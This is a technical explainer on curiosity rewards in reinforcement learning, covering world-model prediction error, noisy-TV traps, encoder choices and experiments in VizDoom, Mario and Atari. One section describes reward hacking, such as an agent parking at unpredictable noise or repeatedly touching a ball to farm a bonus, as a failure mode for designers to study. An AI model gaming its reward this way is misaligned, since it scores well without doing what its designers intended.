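# Curiosity rewards from a world model's prediction error, and the encoders that defeat them

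## The parts of a curious agent

Curiosity-driven exploration is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and error. A curious agent computes a reward for itself, on top of any reward that its task supplies. This reward is usually based on how badly the agent's own model of the world predicted what happened next, on the reasoning that large errors mark places where the agent still has something to learn. Jürgen Schmidhuber published the first versions in 1991, and *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) still builds on his formulas. But the size of the error depends on how the agent represents its observations, and the agent often learns that representation too. A bad representation can make the error vanish while the agent knows little, or keep it high when nothing remains to learn.

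### The reinforcement-learning loop

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the field's problem as that of an agent learning its behaviour through trial and error in a dynamic environment. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current frame of a video game. The part of the agent called the policy uses this observation to choose an action, such as pushing the joystick. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a number that scores the step and can be zero or negative. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

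Most algorithms shrink later rewards before adding them. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes the sum as the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives twenty steps after the first counts for about an eighth of its original value.

An agent's designer chooses whether its rewards come from the task or from the agent itself. Rewards from the task, such as points in a game, are extrinsic, and those from the agent are intrinsic. A curiosity reward is an intrinsic reward based on the errors of the agent's world model or on changes in those errors. Yuan takes the distinction from human motivation, where examination grades are an extrinsic reason to act, while an infant waves its arms for no reason outside the activity. The training algorithm uses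 only the reward's numerical value, so it works the same way for both kinds. In the diagram of the loop in Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent computes all its rewards internally by comparing its own state with its current goal.

A policy is usually a neural network, a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient training improves the network in small steps. For each parameter, the algorithm calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The algorithm then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. In the simplest policy-gradient method that Yuan describes, the agent plays through an episode and adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action. It then adjusts the parameters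 to make each action more probable, in proportion to that action's sum.

That proportionality is a problem when rewards are rare. For example, a corridor might have twenty doors, each with one button that opens it and another that ends the attempt, and the only reward behind the last door. An untrained policy that presses buttons at random gets through all twenty doors with probability 1/2²⁰, a little under one in a million. On every other attempt the rewards sum to zero, so the parameters don't change, even after ten thousand failures. Murphy calls this sparse reward, meaning that the reward is zero for almost all situations and actions.

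Older remedies add randomness, as in an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. This doesn't help in the corridor, where all the estimates are still equal. Murphy also notes that such policies tend to switch from one course of action to another without following any of them far. A curiosity reward instead gives the agent a nonzero reward for steps where the task reward is zero. The first open door in the corridor can then earn the agent a reward if its model failed to predict what was behind it.

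### World models and encoders

A world model, or forward model, is a learned function that takes the current situation and an action and predicts what follows. Many agents use one for planning. A curious agent also uses it to compute a reward from the gap between prediction and outcome. Training a world model needs no human labels, because the agent observes the actual outcome one step later. The agent then calculates the error, for instance as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and updates the model with a gradient step that would have reduced it.

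Observations are often large. A camera image has many thousands of pixel values, most of which matter little to anything the agent might do. An encoder is a function, learned or fixed, that turns an observation into a short list of numbers called its features. In a curious agent with an encoder, the world model takes the action and the current observation's features and predicts the next observation's features. The agent then encodes the actual next observation and measures the distance between its features and the predicted ones.

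The encoder affects the reward in two ways, because it produces both the features the world model predicts from and the features it must predict. The error at every step includes all the features the encoder keeps in the target, but nothing it leaves out, however badly the agent would have predicted it. If the encoder gives every observation the same features (collapse), there is no error at all.

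### A lamp and a coin

A toy world small enough to work out by hand makes these effects easy to follow. At each step the agent presses a switch to one of two positions, +1 or −1. The next observation is a pair of numbers:

- the lamp, c, which is +1 or −1 and takes the value of the agent's last press;
- the coin, n, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and lands afresh at every step, whatever the agent does.

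There are four possible observations. The lamp follows a rule the agent can learn, while the coin follows no rule. An encoder for this world could pass on both numbers, the lamp alone, the coin alone, a weighted mixture of the two, or nothing.

The first example is a world model with no encoder and two parameters, w and b. It predicts that the lamp will equal w times the press, and that the coin will equal b. Both parameters start at zero, so both predictions do too. Gradient descent trains the model on the squared error with a step size of 0.1. The lamp's squared error is (1 − w)², and each update closes a fifth of the distance between w and 1, which multiplies the error by 0.64. Each update also moves b a fifth of the way towards the value of the side the coin has just landed on.

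| Updates made | Lamp: squared error | Coin: average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.11 |

The lamp's error falls toward zero, but the coin's error rises a little because the updates push b back and forth after flips that carry no information about the next one. Smaller steps would shrink that excess of 0.11, but no step size brings the average below 1. The best prediction is 0, even though the coin never takes that value. Always predicting +1, or always predicting −1, would be worse because the error would be 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2.

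### Reducible and irreducible error

The average squared error of any prediction splits into two parts:

average squared error = variance of the outcome + (mean outcome − prediction)²

The variance and the mean here are conditional on the model's inputs. The second term is the reducible error, because learning to predict better can bring it to zero. The variance is the irreducible error. It comes from chance, so no learning removes it. Given the press, the lamp has variance 0 and the coin has variance 1. Statisticians call reducible uncertainty epistemic and irreducible uncertainty aleatoric. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as this variance and epistemic uncertainty as everything else.

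A single observation can contain both reducible and irreducible error. A coin that shows +1 seven times in ten and −1 otherwise has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.84, so a model that starts by predicting 0 has an average squared error of 1.00, of which 0.16 is reducible. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), someone who has flipped such a coin a thousand times knows its bias far better than someone who has flipped it a handful of times, but the next flip is just as random for both. Learning the bias is also slow. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states that the error in the estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many tosses.

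The first row of the table shows that the lamp and the coin have the same error, 1.00, before training, so a curious agent cannot tell from the error which one is worth studying. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same point about probabilities. A learner that knows a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does a learner that has no idea of the coin's bias and averages over all possible biases. In the paper's example of ignorance that is easy to cure, a person may be as unsure whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about a coin flip, but they can look the word up in a dictionary.

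Bhaskara and Wang built a larger version of the lamp and coin to study this problem. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and each cell shows the agent a pattern of 200 black-or-white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same pattern, while in the other half every visit produces a new random one. A model's best prediction in the random half is 0.5 for every pixel, which is always a distance of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, from the pattern that appears. They call this distance the noise floor. Unlike the plain lamp and coin, the grid also lets the policy choose where to spend its time.

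The line between the two kinds of error is less firm than the formula suggests, because the variance depends on what the model receives as input. If the agent presses the switch at random and the world model receives the current observation but not the press, the best prediction of the lamp's next value is 0, the error stays at 1, and the lamp is as unpredictable as the coin. Conversely, if the coin is simulated, a model with access to the random-number generator's internal state could in principle predict every flip. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that both kinds depend on the inputs, the outputs and the class of models under consideration. An encoder sets the inputs and the outputs.

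A world model too small to represent a regular pattern will keep making errors on it however long it trains. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count these errors as epistemic because a better class of models would remove them, while Bhaskara and Wang treat them in practice as part of the irreducible error floor because this particular model can't remove them. The second view seems more useful for directing an agent's exploration, though it makes whether an error is irreducible depend on the model as much as on the world.

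### One reward from two sources

An agent with a task and a curiosity reward trains on their weighted sum. In the form that Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it:

total reward = extrinsic reward + η × curiosity reward

The weight η sets how much exploration counts relative to the task reward, and it may shrink during training. Caron and colleagues show that maximizing the sum can also be read as collecting as much extrinsic reward as possible subject to a minimum amount of exploration. With no extrinsic reward, the agent only explores.

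Adding a curiosity term to the reward can change which policy is best. Suppose a task gives 5 points once every hundred steps, the curiosity reward has a weight η of 0.1, and one place in the world yields a curiosity reward of 1 at every step indefinitely. A hundred steps there add 10 points to the total, compared with 5 from the task, so the agent maximizes its total reward by staying there and ignoring the task. Sources of endless unpredictable observations, known as noisy TVs, have this effect on agents rewarded for prediction error. Caron and colleagues therefore want a bonus that fades to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

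An agent that settles in such a corner is reward hacking, because it scores highly on the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it, step away and touch it again for the whole match. A safeguard for such bonuses has been known since 1999. The designer gives each situation a fixed value, called its potential, and rewards the agent with the (discounted) change in potential from one step to the next. Stepping away from the ball then cancels the reward for touching it, so the loop yields no net reward, and the policy that was best for the original task remains the best. Curiosity rewards in general have no such guarantee. Yuan writes that intrinsic rewards may change the optimal policy, but defends them on the ground that they improve exploration in experiments.

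Nothing that happens inside the agent changes what counts as touching the ball, so the football bonus stays fixed. But the world model and the encoder that compute a curiosity reward are parts of the agent, and training changes them while the policy learns from the reward. The reward can therefore rise or fall because the agent has found or learnt something, or only because the encoder has changed what it passes on.

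## Paying an agent to prove its own model wrong

The simplest curiosity reward is the world model's prediction error. Schmidhuber described the idea in a 1990 technical report and published it in February 1991, in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. He restated it that November in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, where he defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions. He rewards the controller, his word for the policy, whenever the world model's predictions don't match reality. Any sensible reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the controller to cause such mismatches.

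### One step of the loop

A single step runs in this order:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the world model predicts the next observation from the current one and that action.
2. The agent carries out the action and receives the actual next observation.
3. It measures the distance between prediction and outcome, and pays the policy this error as its curiosity reward.
4. The world model takes a gradient step that would have made the error on this same transition smaller.
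5. The policy trains on the reward, so actions that led to large errors become more probable.

The agent has to measure the error before it updates the model. In the lamp-and-coin world, the first press earns 1.00 for the lamp if the agent measures first, and 0.64 if it updates first. Larger gradient steps widen the difference. If the model memorized each outcome in one update, an agent that updated first would never earn any reward.

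The error can be a squared distance, as it was for the lamp and the coin:

reward = ‖next observation − predicted next observation‖²

Schmidhuber's version is half of this, a difference that the weight on the curiosity reward can absorb. Other world models give a probability to every possible next observation instead of making a single guess. The usual error for these is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened:

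reward = −log q(next observation | current observation, action)

Here q stands for the model's probabilities. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome that the model assigned probability 1 earns 0 bits, a probability of 1/2 earns 1 bit, and 1/8 earns 3 bits. An outcome assigned probability 0 would earn an infinite reward.

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) defines prediction-error curiosity as average surprisal and gives squared error as its main example. If the model puts a bell curve with fixed standard deviation σ around its prediction, surprisal in natural logarithms equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant.

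### A contest that should end

The policy and the world model draw opposite scores from the same number. "The loss of M is the gain of C," as Schmidhuber (2020) puts it in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, with M for the model and C for the controller. Jarrett and colleagues write the contest as

max over policies, min over models, of the expected sum of −log q(x′ | x, a)

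where x is the current situation, a the action and x′ what follows. The expectation covers the situations that the policy brings about. The model adjusts to give those outcomes as much probability as it can, while the policy adjusts to find transitions where the model still does badly. The policy doesn't have to plan with the model, which may serve only to compute the reward. In Schmidhuber's first version the two were more closely connected. The gradient of the error ran back through the model into the controller, which could then learn directly how to change its outputs to make the error larger.

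When the policy finds something the model predicts badly, the model also trains on that example, so the reward should fade. The reward from the lamp shrinks with every press, and the total levels off at about 2.8 however long the agent keeps pressing the switch. Once the errors in one place have shrunk, the policy can get more reward elsewhere. Schmidhuber wrote that the controller gets "bored" and starts to focus on parts of the environment that are still unpredictable.

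The prediction errors that the agent seeks need not be nearby. The policy maximizes the discounted sum of rewards, so it will cross familiar areas to reach a large enough error. The policy also lags behind the model because it learned from errors that the model may have since corrected. The agent can therefore return several times to a place that no longer gives a reward.

Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, argue that because of this fading, curiosity rewards don't distort the agent's task much. An agent rewarded for eating three times a day keeps receiving that reward, whereas a discovery earns a reward only until the agent has learned it. In a fully learnable environment, the curiosity reward eventually becomes negligible compared with the extrinsic one.

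That conclusion holds only if the environment is fully learnable. Suppose the agent could look at only the lamp or only the coin at each step. Three looks at the coin would give a total reward of about 3.1 on average, more than the lamp could ever give, and each further look at the coin would add at least 1.

Schmidhuber described this problem himself in November 1991. He also noted that some parts of an environment follow rules too complex to learn soon, and that rewarding the error itself gives the agent no reason to start with the easy ones. He proposed rewarding the change in the error instead, which is now called learning progress.

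Bhaskara and Wang measured how badly the plain error reward can perform on their grid of half fixed and half random patterns. An agent that started on the boundary moved into the random half within the first few thousand steps and spent none of its late training steps in the fixed, learnable half. They built the grid as a minimal case, with pure noise one step from the start, so the result shows the failure at its worst and is little evidence of how often it happens.

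### How much of a surprise is a mistake

It is tempting to describe such an agent as one that tries to disprove its own world model. How well the description fits depends on where the surprisal comes from. If p stands for the world's actual probabilities, the average surprisal splits in two:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the world's entropy, which doesn't depend on the model's predictions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the world's probabilities and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Only the divergence measures how wrong the model is. Squared error splits similarly into variance and reducible error.

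Coins make the arithmetic easy, with all amounts in bits per flip:

| True chance of heads | Model's probability of heads | Average surprisal | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A model that gives each side of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit at every flip, even though its probabilities are correct. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits when the coin lands heads and 3.32 bits when it lands tails, for an average of 1.74 bits. Training can remove the 0.74 bits that come from the model's error, but not the 1 bit that comes from the coin's randomness.

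Three rows of the table have the same average surprisal of 1 bit, although the model is exactly right about the fair coin, about half wrong about the biased one, and completely uninformative about the coin that always lands heads. Variation in the reward from flip to flip wouldn't distinguish these cases either, because a 50/50 model has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit whichever side comes up.

A single large surprise is also weak evidence that a model is wrong. A model that correctly gives a biased coin a 0.9 chance of heads will still have a surprisal of 3.32 bits whenever the coin lands tails, which is about one flip in ten. Only a long series of flips with too many tails would count against the model.

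Jarrett and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on a hidden die. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the result, but this doesn't mean that they misunderstand the game or would understand it better after more bets. By the formula above, a player who knows the rules perfectly still has an average surprisal of about 0.65 bits per bet, so an agent rewarded for surprisal could go on betting forever.

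In a deterministic world the entropy is zero, so all surprisal is divergence and "disprove" is more accurate, though still a little strong. In the last row of the table, the model favors neither side of the coin, so an agent that flips it fills a gap in the model without disproving anything.

Average surprisal is always at least as large as the divergence, so an agent with this reward never underestimates its model's error. Jarrett and colleagues want a reward that keeps this property but also shrinks to zero as the model becomes accurate. Average surprisal never falls below the entropy, even with unlimited experience. The agent can't subtract the entropy because it doesn't know how random the world is.

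Suppose both sides play the max-min contest perfectly and the model is flexible enough to represent the world. Once the model has fully adapted to a policy, the divergence term from the same split is zero on the transitions that policy produces, so the inner minimum is the entropy alone. The best policy is then the one that finds the most random part of the world. In a deterministic world the minimum is zero for every policy, so all policies score the same. Any useful exploration must therefore come before the model has fully adapted.

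An agent can also seek out uncertain outcomes in advance instead of waiting for errors, but it runs into the same problem. *Receding Horizon Curiosity* (Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues, 2019) describes a common method called uncertainty sampling, in which a learner asks for the data point whose outcome its model is least certain about. The method fails in random systems because it can't distinguish randomness from gaps in the model's knowledge.

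### Betting on experiments

One way to keep chance out of the reward is to use an environment where the same action always has the same result. Schmidhuber argued in 2020 that a generative adversarial network, a 2014 method for producing realistic images, is a curious agent in such an environment. The generator is a policy whose only action is to output an image. The environment returns 1 if the image belongs to a given collection and 0 otherwise, and the discriminator is a world model that predicts this value. The value for a given image never changes, so the generator can't earn reward from random outcomes as an agent watching a noisy TV can.

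Schmidhuber had proposed a more general contest in a 1997 report and again in a 2002 book chapter. The agent has two learning modules, which he calls the left brain and the right brain. Together they compose an experiment, a program that may act on the environment or on the agent's own memory and returns yes or no. For instance, an experiment might run a program until it halts and check whether memory cell 15 contains the number 5. Each module can predict the result. If their predictions differ, they may agree to run the experiment, and a stake such as 1.0 moves from the loser to the winner.

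A fair coin yields no reward on average under this rule, because if the left module bets on heads and the right one on tails, each wins half the time. A surprisal reward would instead give 1 bit per flip. Schmidhuber also suggests a small penalty for every step of computation, which would make both modules lose reward on average when they bet on the coin.

The lamp, by contrast, follows the switch, and if only the left module has learned this, it wins every bet until the right module learns it too. After that, their predictions agree and they have nothing to bet on. Each module gains by finding questions that the other gets wrong and by learning whatever it keeps losing on.

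The weakness is that both modules can make the same wrong prediction. If both give a fair coin a 0.9 chance of heads, they never bet on it, and the 0.74 bits of error remain. They also have no reason to bet on a pattern that neither has begun to learn, since neither predicts a win. Schmidhuber counts this as an advantage because it keeps the agent away from questions that are too hard for now. But it also means that one module has to learn to predict such a pattern better than the other by some other means before the bets direct any effort to it.

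Herrmann and colleagues later built a system around yes/no experiments, with a controller and a world model in place of the two brains. The controller generates the parameters of a small neural network, which then acts in the environment for a set time and outputs a yes or a no. The world model predicts that answer beforehand from the parameters and the starting situation. The controller's reward is the answer's surprisal under the world model, minus 0.1 for every time step.

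The test world is a flat area where a fixed force field pushes the agent around. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 100, but the gradient gives the controller no information about where the goal is. The world is deterministic, so plain prediction error is a safe reward there.

Over 30 runs, the controller's experiments reached the goal more often per step than random experiments did. Without the curiosity reward, the agent usually failed to reach the goal at all. The length of the experiments doesn't explain the gap between the controller and the random baseline. Random experiments averaged 50 steps and the controller's averaged 22.9, but random experiments of about 20 steps gave much the same results as the longer ones.

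The controller's experiments also grew longer during training, despite the penalty for every step. Early on, it could find short experiments whose answers the model got wrong. As the model became more accurate on new experiments, the controller needed longer ones to find errors. The shrinking reward pushed it toward more complicated experiments, roughly as a designer would hope.

The full design that Herrmann and colleagues propose instead bases the reward on how much an experiment's result changes the model's predictions. The agent gets a large reward when a confident prediction turns out wrong, and almost none when a 50/50 prediction stays at 50/50. They tried this reward only on networks that run without any environment. It declined steadily after a short initial phase, though they point out that some decline is automatic, because each new experiment is a smaller part of the model's training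 data.

### Predicting where the model will fail

In the basic loop, the reward comes after the surprise, so the policy has to learn from past rewards where the next one might be. Schultheis and colleagues compared this with planning ahead on three classical control problems: a car that has to rock its way up a hill, a pendulum, and a pole on a moving cart. Their agent planned whole sequences of actions that it expected to be informative. Its world model became accurate sooner than that of a standard reinforcement-learning agent with squared prediction error as its bonus. Agents with a bonus for information gain also learned more slowly than the planner, which suggests that planning ahead mattered more than the choice of bonus. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the planner differed from the other agents in other ways too.

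In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) built an agent that explicitly predicts its own errors. The agent is a sphere with a camera in a simulated 10-by-10-metre room. The room contains one or two objects, such as cones and cylinders, which the agent can push or turn when they are in view and within 2 metres. The agent has no task and no extrinsic reward.

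In the main version, the world model infers an action from the images before and after it. A separate network, the self-model, takes the latest images and a candidate action and predicts the world model's error at each of the next T steps. Errors beyond the first step depend on what the agent does later, so the self-model has to predict an average over the agent's likely behaviour. The agent adds up the predicted errors for each candidate action and chooses an action at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher totals.

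At first the agent behaved like a random one, mostly moving itself and rarely touching anything. The world model's error fell as the model learned the effects of the agent's own motion. Then the error rose again because the agent had begun to seek out objects, which are much harder to predict. This rise came from the agent choosing harder examples, so it was not the bad sign it would be in a normal training run.

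Interactions with the object grew to about 60% of all frames. They increased far less, or not at all, in control agents that acted at random. The forecasts also guided the agent's movement. The self-model predicted larger errors if the agent turned around to look for an object when none was in view, or approached one that was far away.

When the room held two objects and the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, the agent reached a further stage in which it gathered both objects and played with them together, and the world model's error rose again. This never happened with a horizon of 5 steps, presumably because bringing two objects together takes longer than that to yield a reward.

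Large errors alone wouldn't show that the agent was learning anything, so Haber and colleagues also tested what the world model had learned. They report better performance at predicting how objects move and at detecting, locating and recognizing them. The check matters because their simulated room can produce errors that training can't eliminate, even without a noisy TV. For example, an object pressed straight into the floor doesn't move however hard the agent presses, so the world model can't infer the force from the images.

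Haber and colleagues also built a version with a forward world model, which predicts the features of the next image. Those features come from the encoder that learned to infer actions. This agent also turned to objects, but it never reached the stage of gathering and playing with two at once, even with a long horizon. Both versions chose actions to maximize the world model's expected error, but their models had to predict different things.

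## Choosing what the model must predict: pixels or features

A curious agent with a camera could try to predict every pixel of its next image. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) argue against this in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, using the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The breeze is hard to model and the position of each leaf is even harder to predict, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves don't affect it.

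The squared error on an image is a sum over its pixels, so each part of the scene counts in proportion to its area. The images in Pathak and colleagues' experiments measure 42 by 42 pixels, or 1,764 in all. Suppose random static covers 40% of such an image, and each static pixel is equally likely to take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Even the best possible prediction then has an average squared error of about 59 per frame. A white five-by-five-pixel object that appears unexpectedly on a black background adds only 25, and only until the world model learns to predict it.

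Pixel errors can be useless even without static. In *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015) trained a world model on raw Atari frames and found that it produced nearly the same bonus at most time steps. A bonus that barely varies doesn't steer the policy toward any particular states.

Pathak and colleagues divide the causes of change in an agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), and things it doesn't control and that don't affect it (such as moving leaves). A good encoder would produce features that capture the first two and ignore the third. It is difficult to find a training signal that produces such features without a designer choosing them by hand for every environment.

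### Features that can rebuild the image

Stadie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. Theirs reduces an Atari frame to 128 numbers and then expands them into a full image. They trained it on 250,000 frames to reduce the squared difference between each frame and its reconstruction. For the encoder, they kept the layers up to the sixth, slightly past the narrowest, because features from the sixth layer gave better scores in the game Seaquest. A separate two-layer world model predicts the next frame's features from the current features and the action, and its errors don't train the encoder.

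The agent adds this bonus to the game score:

bonus = weight × (error / largest error so far) / (C × t)

Here C is a constant and t is the number of time steps. Dividing by t makes the bonus fade on a fixed schedule, whether or not the world model has learned anything. That limits how long noise can keep attracting the agent, but it also shrinks the reward for a place the agent first reaches late in training.

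Stadie and colleagues tested the bonus on 14 games that had been hard for earlier methods. Some agents used a fixed encoder, trained before the policy began to learn, and others retrained the encoder during play. In Seaquest, the best score rose from 2,106 without the bonus to 4,472 with the retrained encoder, and in Bowling from 68 to 133. In Frostbite, the fixed encoder did better than the retrained one, 649 against 380. No method scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers say the bonus led to the fastest learning on 7 of the 14 games, but it was ahead on only 6 in their table of learning speeds.

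In Q\*bert the bonus lowered the score from 4,649 to about 3,300. The game's background changes colour after the first level, and the world model couldn't adapt quickly, so almost every state earned about the same bonus. An autoencoder is prone to this kind of failure because it keeps whatever helps to rebuild the image. A large patch of colour helps more than a small enemy, so the autoencoder drops small details first, even when they matter to the game.

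A variational autoencoder (VAE) also learns by reconstruction, but its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each feature instead of a single value. Its loss adds a penalty that keeps these distributions close to a fixed bell curve. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used the means as features in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They expected the means to summarize the image briefly and almost completely, but thought they might still contain irrelevant details such as noise.

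### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues trained their encoder as part of an inverse model, which infers the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The features only need to contain information that helps infer the action, so they can omit moving leaves, which provide none.

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) consists of three networks:

- The encoder turns an observation, made up of the current frame and the three before it in shades of grey, into 288 features.
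- The inverse model takes the features of two consecutive observations and gives a probability to each action that the agent could have taken between them.
- The forward model, which is the world model, takes the current features and the action and predicts the next 288 features.

The curiosity reward is the forward model's error, with a scaling factor η:

reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted next features − actual next features‖²

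The inverse loss, L_I, is the surprisal of the action that the agent really took. The forward loss, L_F, is half the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features. Training minimizes a weighted sum:

−λ × (expected total reward) + (1 − β) × L_I + β × L_F

Pathak and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and β to 0.2, so the inverse loss has four times the weight of the forward loss. The total reward includes any extrinsic reward. Policy-gradient training treats each reward as a fixed number, so the reward term adjusts the policy without pushing the encoder to increase the prediction error.

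The lamp-and-coin world shows what each loss contributes. Suppose the agent presses each side of the switch half the time, the features keep their values of +1 and −1, and both models are as good as they can be:

| The encoder passes on | Inverse loss | Forward loss | 0.8 × inverse + 0.2 × forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the lamp and the coin | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| nothing | 0.69 | 0 | 0.55 |
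| the coin | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The inverse loss penalizes an encoder that passes on nothing, because the inverse model then has to guess the press. But the loss is zero whether the encoder passes on the lamp alone or both the lamp and the coin, since the inverse model can ignore the coin. Pathak and colleagues are right that the encoder has no incentive to represent things like the coin, but the inverse loss gives it no incentive to drop them either. In the table, only the forward loss favors dropping the coin.

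Pathak and colleagues don't make it entirely clear whether the forward loss was meant to train the encoder. They describe the features as learned from the inverse task, but their formula minimizes both losses together, and the forward loss depends on the encoder. Someone building the module can block this influence with a stop-gradient, which keeps a training signal from changing a given part of the network. Errors in predicting the coin would then have no effect on the encoder.

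*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) later trained an encoder with both losses, using images of coloured dots on a white canvas. Some dots moved with the agent's action and others moved at random. The encoder had 64 features. With one controlled dot and one random dot, nearly all the variation in the features lay along two directions, as many as the controlled dot needs for its position. In a harder scene with two independent dots, a pair that moved together and a random dot, it lay along six, again matching what the actions controlled. The encoder had dropped the random dot in both scenes. This is direct evidence for what Pathak and colleagues had only argued, although the images were very simple and the actions were random displacements rather than the choices of a curious policy.

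Dropping everything the agent doesn't control also leaves out more than Pathak and colleagues wanted. In their example, the other driver's car can affect the agent, so good features should include it. But that car's position doesn't help to infer how the agent has just turned its own wheel, at least until the two collide. Burda and colleagues say the main risk of inverse-dynamics features is that they may leave out important things the agent can't immediately affect.

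### Doom and Mario

Pathak and colleagues first tested the module in VizDoom, a research version of the 3-D shooting game Doom. The map has nine rooms joined by corridors, and the agent can move forward, left or right, or do nothing. It receives an extrinsic reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise, and each attempt lasts at most 2,100 steps. They made the task harder by starting the agent farther from the vest. The best route takes 270 steps in the "sparse" task and 350 in the "very sparse" one.

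On the sparse task, agents with the module scored 100%, while agents trained with the same policy-training algorithm, A3C, but no curiosity scored 0%. VIME, an earlier method that rewards information gain, scored 46.1% on average, with a median of 27.1%. The VIME comparison is loose because those scores came from another group's paper and a different policy-training algorithm, TRPO, which alone scored 26.0% on this task, compared with 0% for A3C.

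A closer comparison is with a version of the module that has no inverse model and whose forward model predicts the pixels of the next image. This version learned about as fast as the full module on the sparse task. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the fixed starting room, where the agent sees the same textures at the start of every attempt. Predicting pixels worked less well when the agent could start in any of 17 places, with different textures to learn. On the very sparse task, the pixel version never reached the vest, while the full module achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs. They describe three runs per method, so 66% probably means two runs out of three.

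In a further test on the sparse task, white noise replaced a fixed 40% of the image. The pixel version, which had solved the task without noise, now struggled. The full module still reached a perfect score, although according to the plot's caption it succeeded only most of the time. This noise looks the same in every room, so it can't attract the agent to one place. It can only swamp the rest of the prediction error, and perhaps reward the agent for putting off finding the vest, which ends the attempt. The test therefore shows that the features filter out a constant background. It doesn't cover noise that the agent can seek out or switch on itself, such as the television that Burda and colleagues later put in a maze.

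Without any extrinsic reward, curious agents in VizDoom learned to follow corridors and often crossed the whole map. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, though it received no points for either. It was stopped by a pit at 38% of the level, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

Some of this skill carried over to new levels. Without further training, the policy from Level 1 covered an average distance of 319 on Level 3. An agent trained from scratch on Level 3 averaged only 42, even with more than three times as much training as the Level 1 policy had received. But when Pathak and colleagues let the Level 1 policy continue learning on Level 3 from curiosity alone, its average fell to 97.5. The agent couldn't get past a hard point in the level and could already predict everything before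 it, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its policy slowly got worse.

### An encoder with no training

The encoder that takes the least compute is a neural network whose parameters keep their random initial values. Because it is never trained, its features are arbitrary mixtures of what is in the image. In the lamp-and-coin world, one feature might be 0.8 times the lamp minus 0.5 times the coin. The world model can learn to predict the lamp's part, but the coin's part leaves an error of at least 0.25, however long the model trains. A random encoder can also give nearly the same features to two images that differ in a small but important way.

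A fixed encoder gives the world model stable features to predict. A learned encoder keeps changing those features as it trains, which makes the reward drift, and Burda and colleagues want to minimize this source of drift.

They ask for three properties in a feature space. It should be compact, with few numbers and little irrelevant detail, so that the world model can learn to predict it. It should be sufficient, meaning that it contains everything important, because otherwise the agent may earn nothing for exploring something relevant. And it should be stable, so that the reward doesn't change for reasons unrelated to learning about the world. None of their candidates clearly has all three:

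| Features | What trains the encoder | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | no encoder | no | yes | yes |
| VAE | rebuilding the image | yes | yes | no |
| Inverse dynamics | inferring the action | yes | maybe | no |
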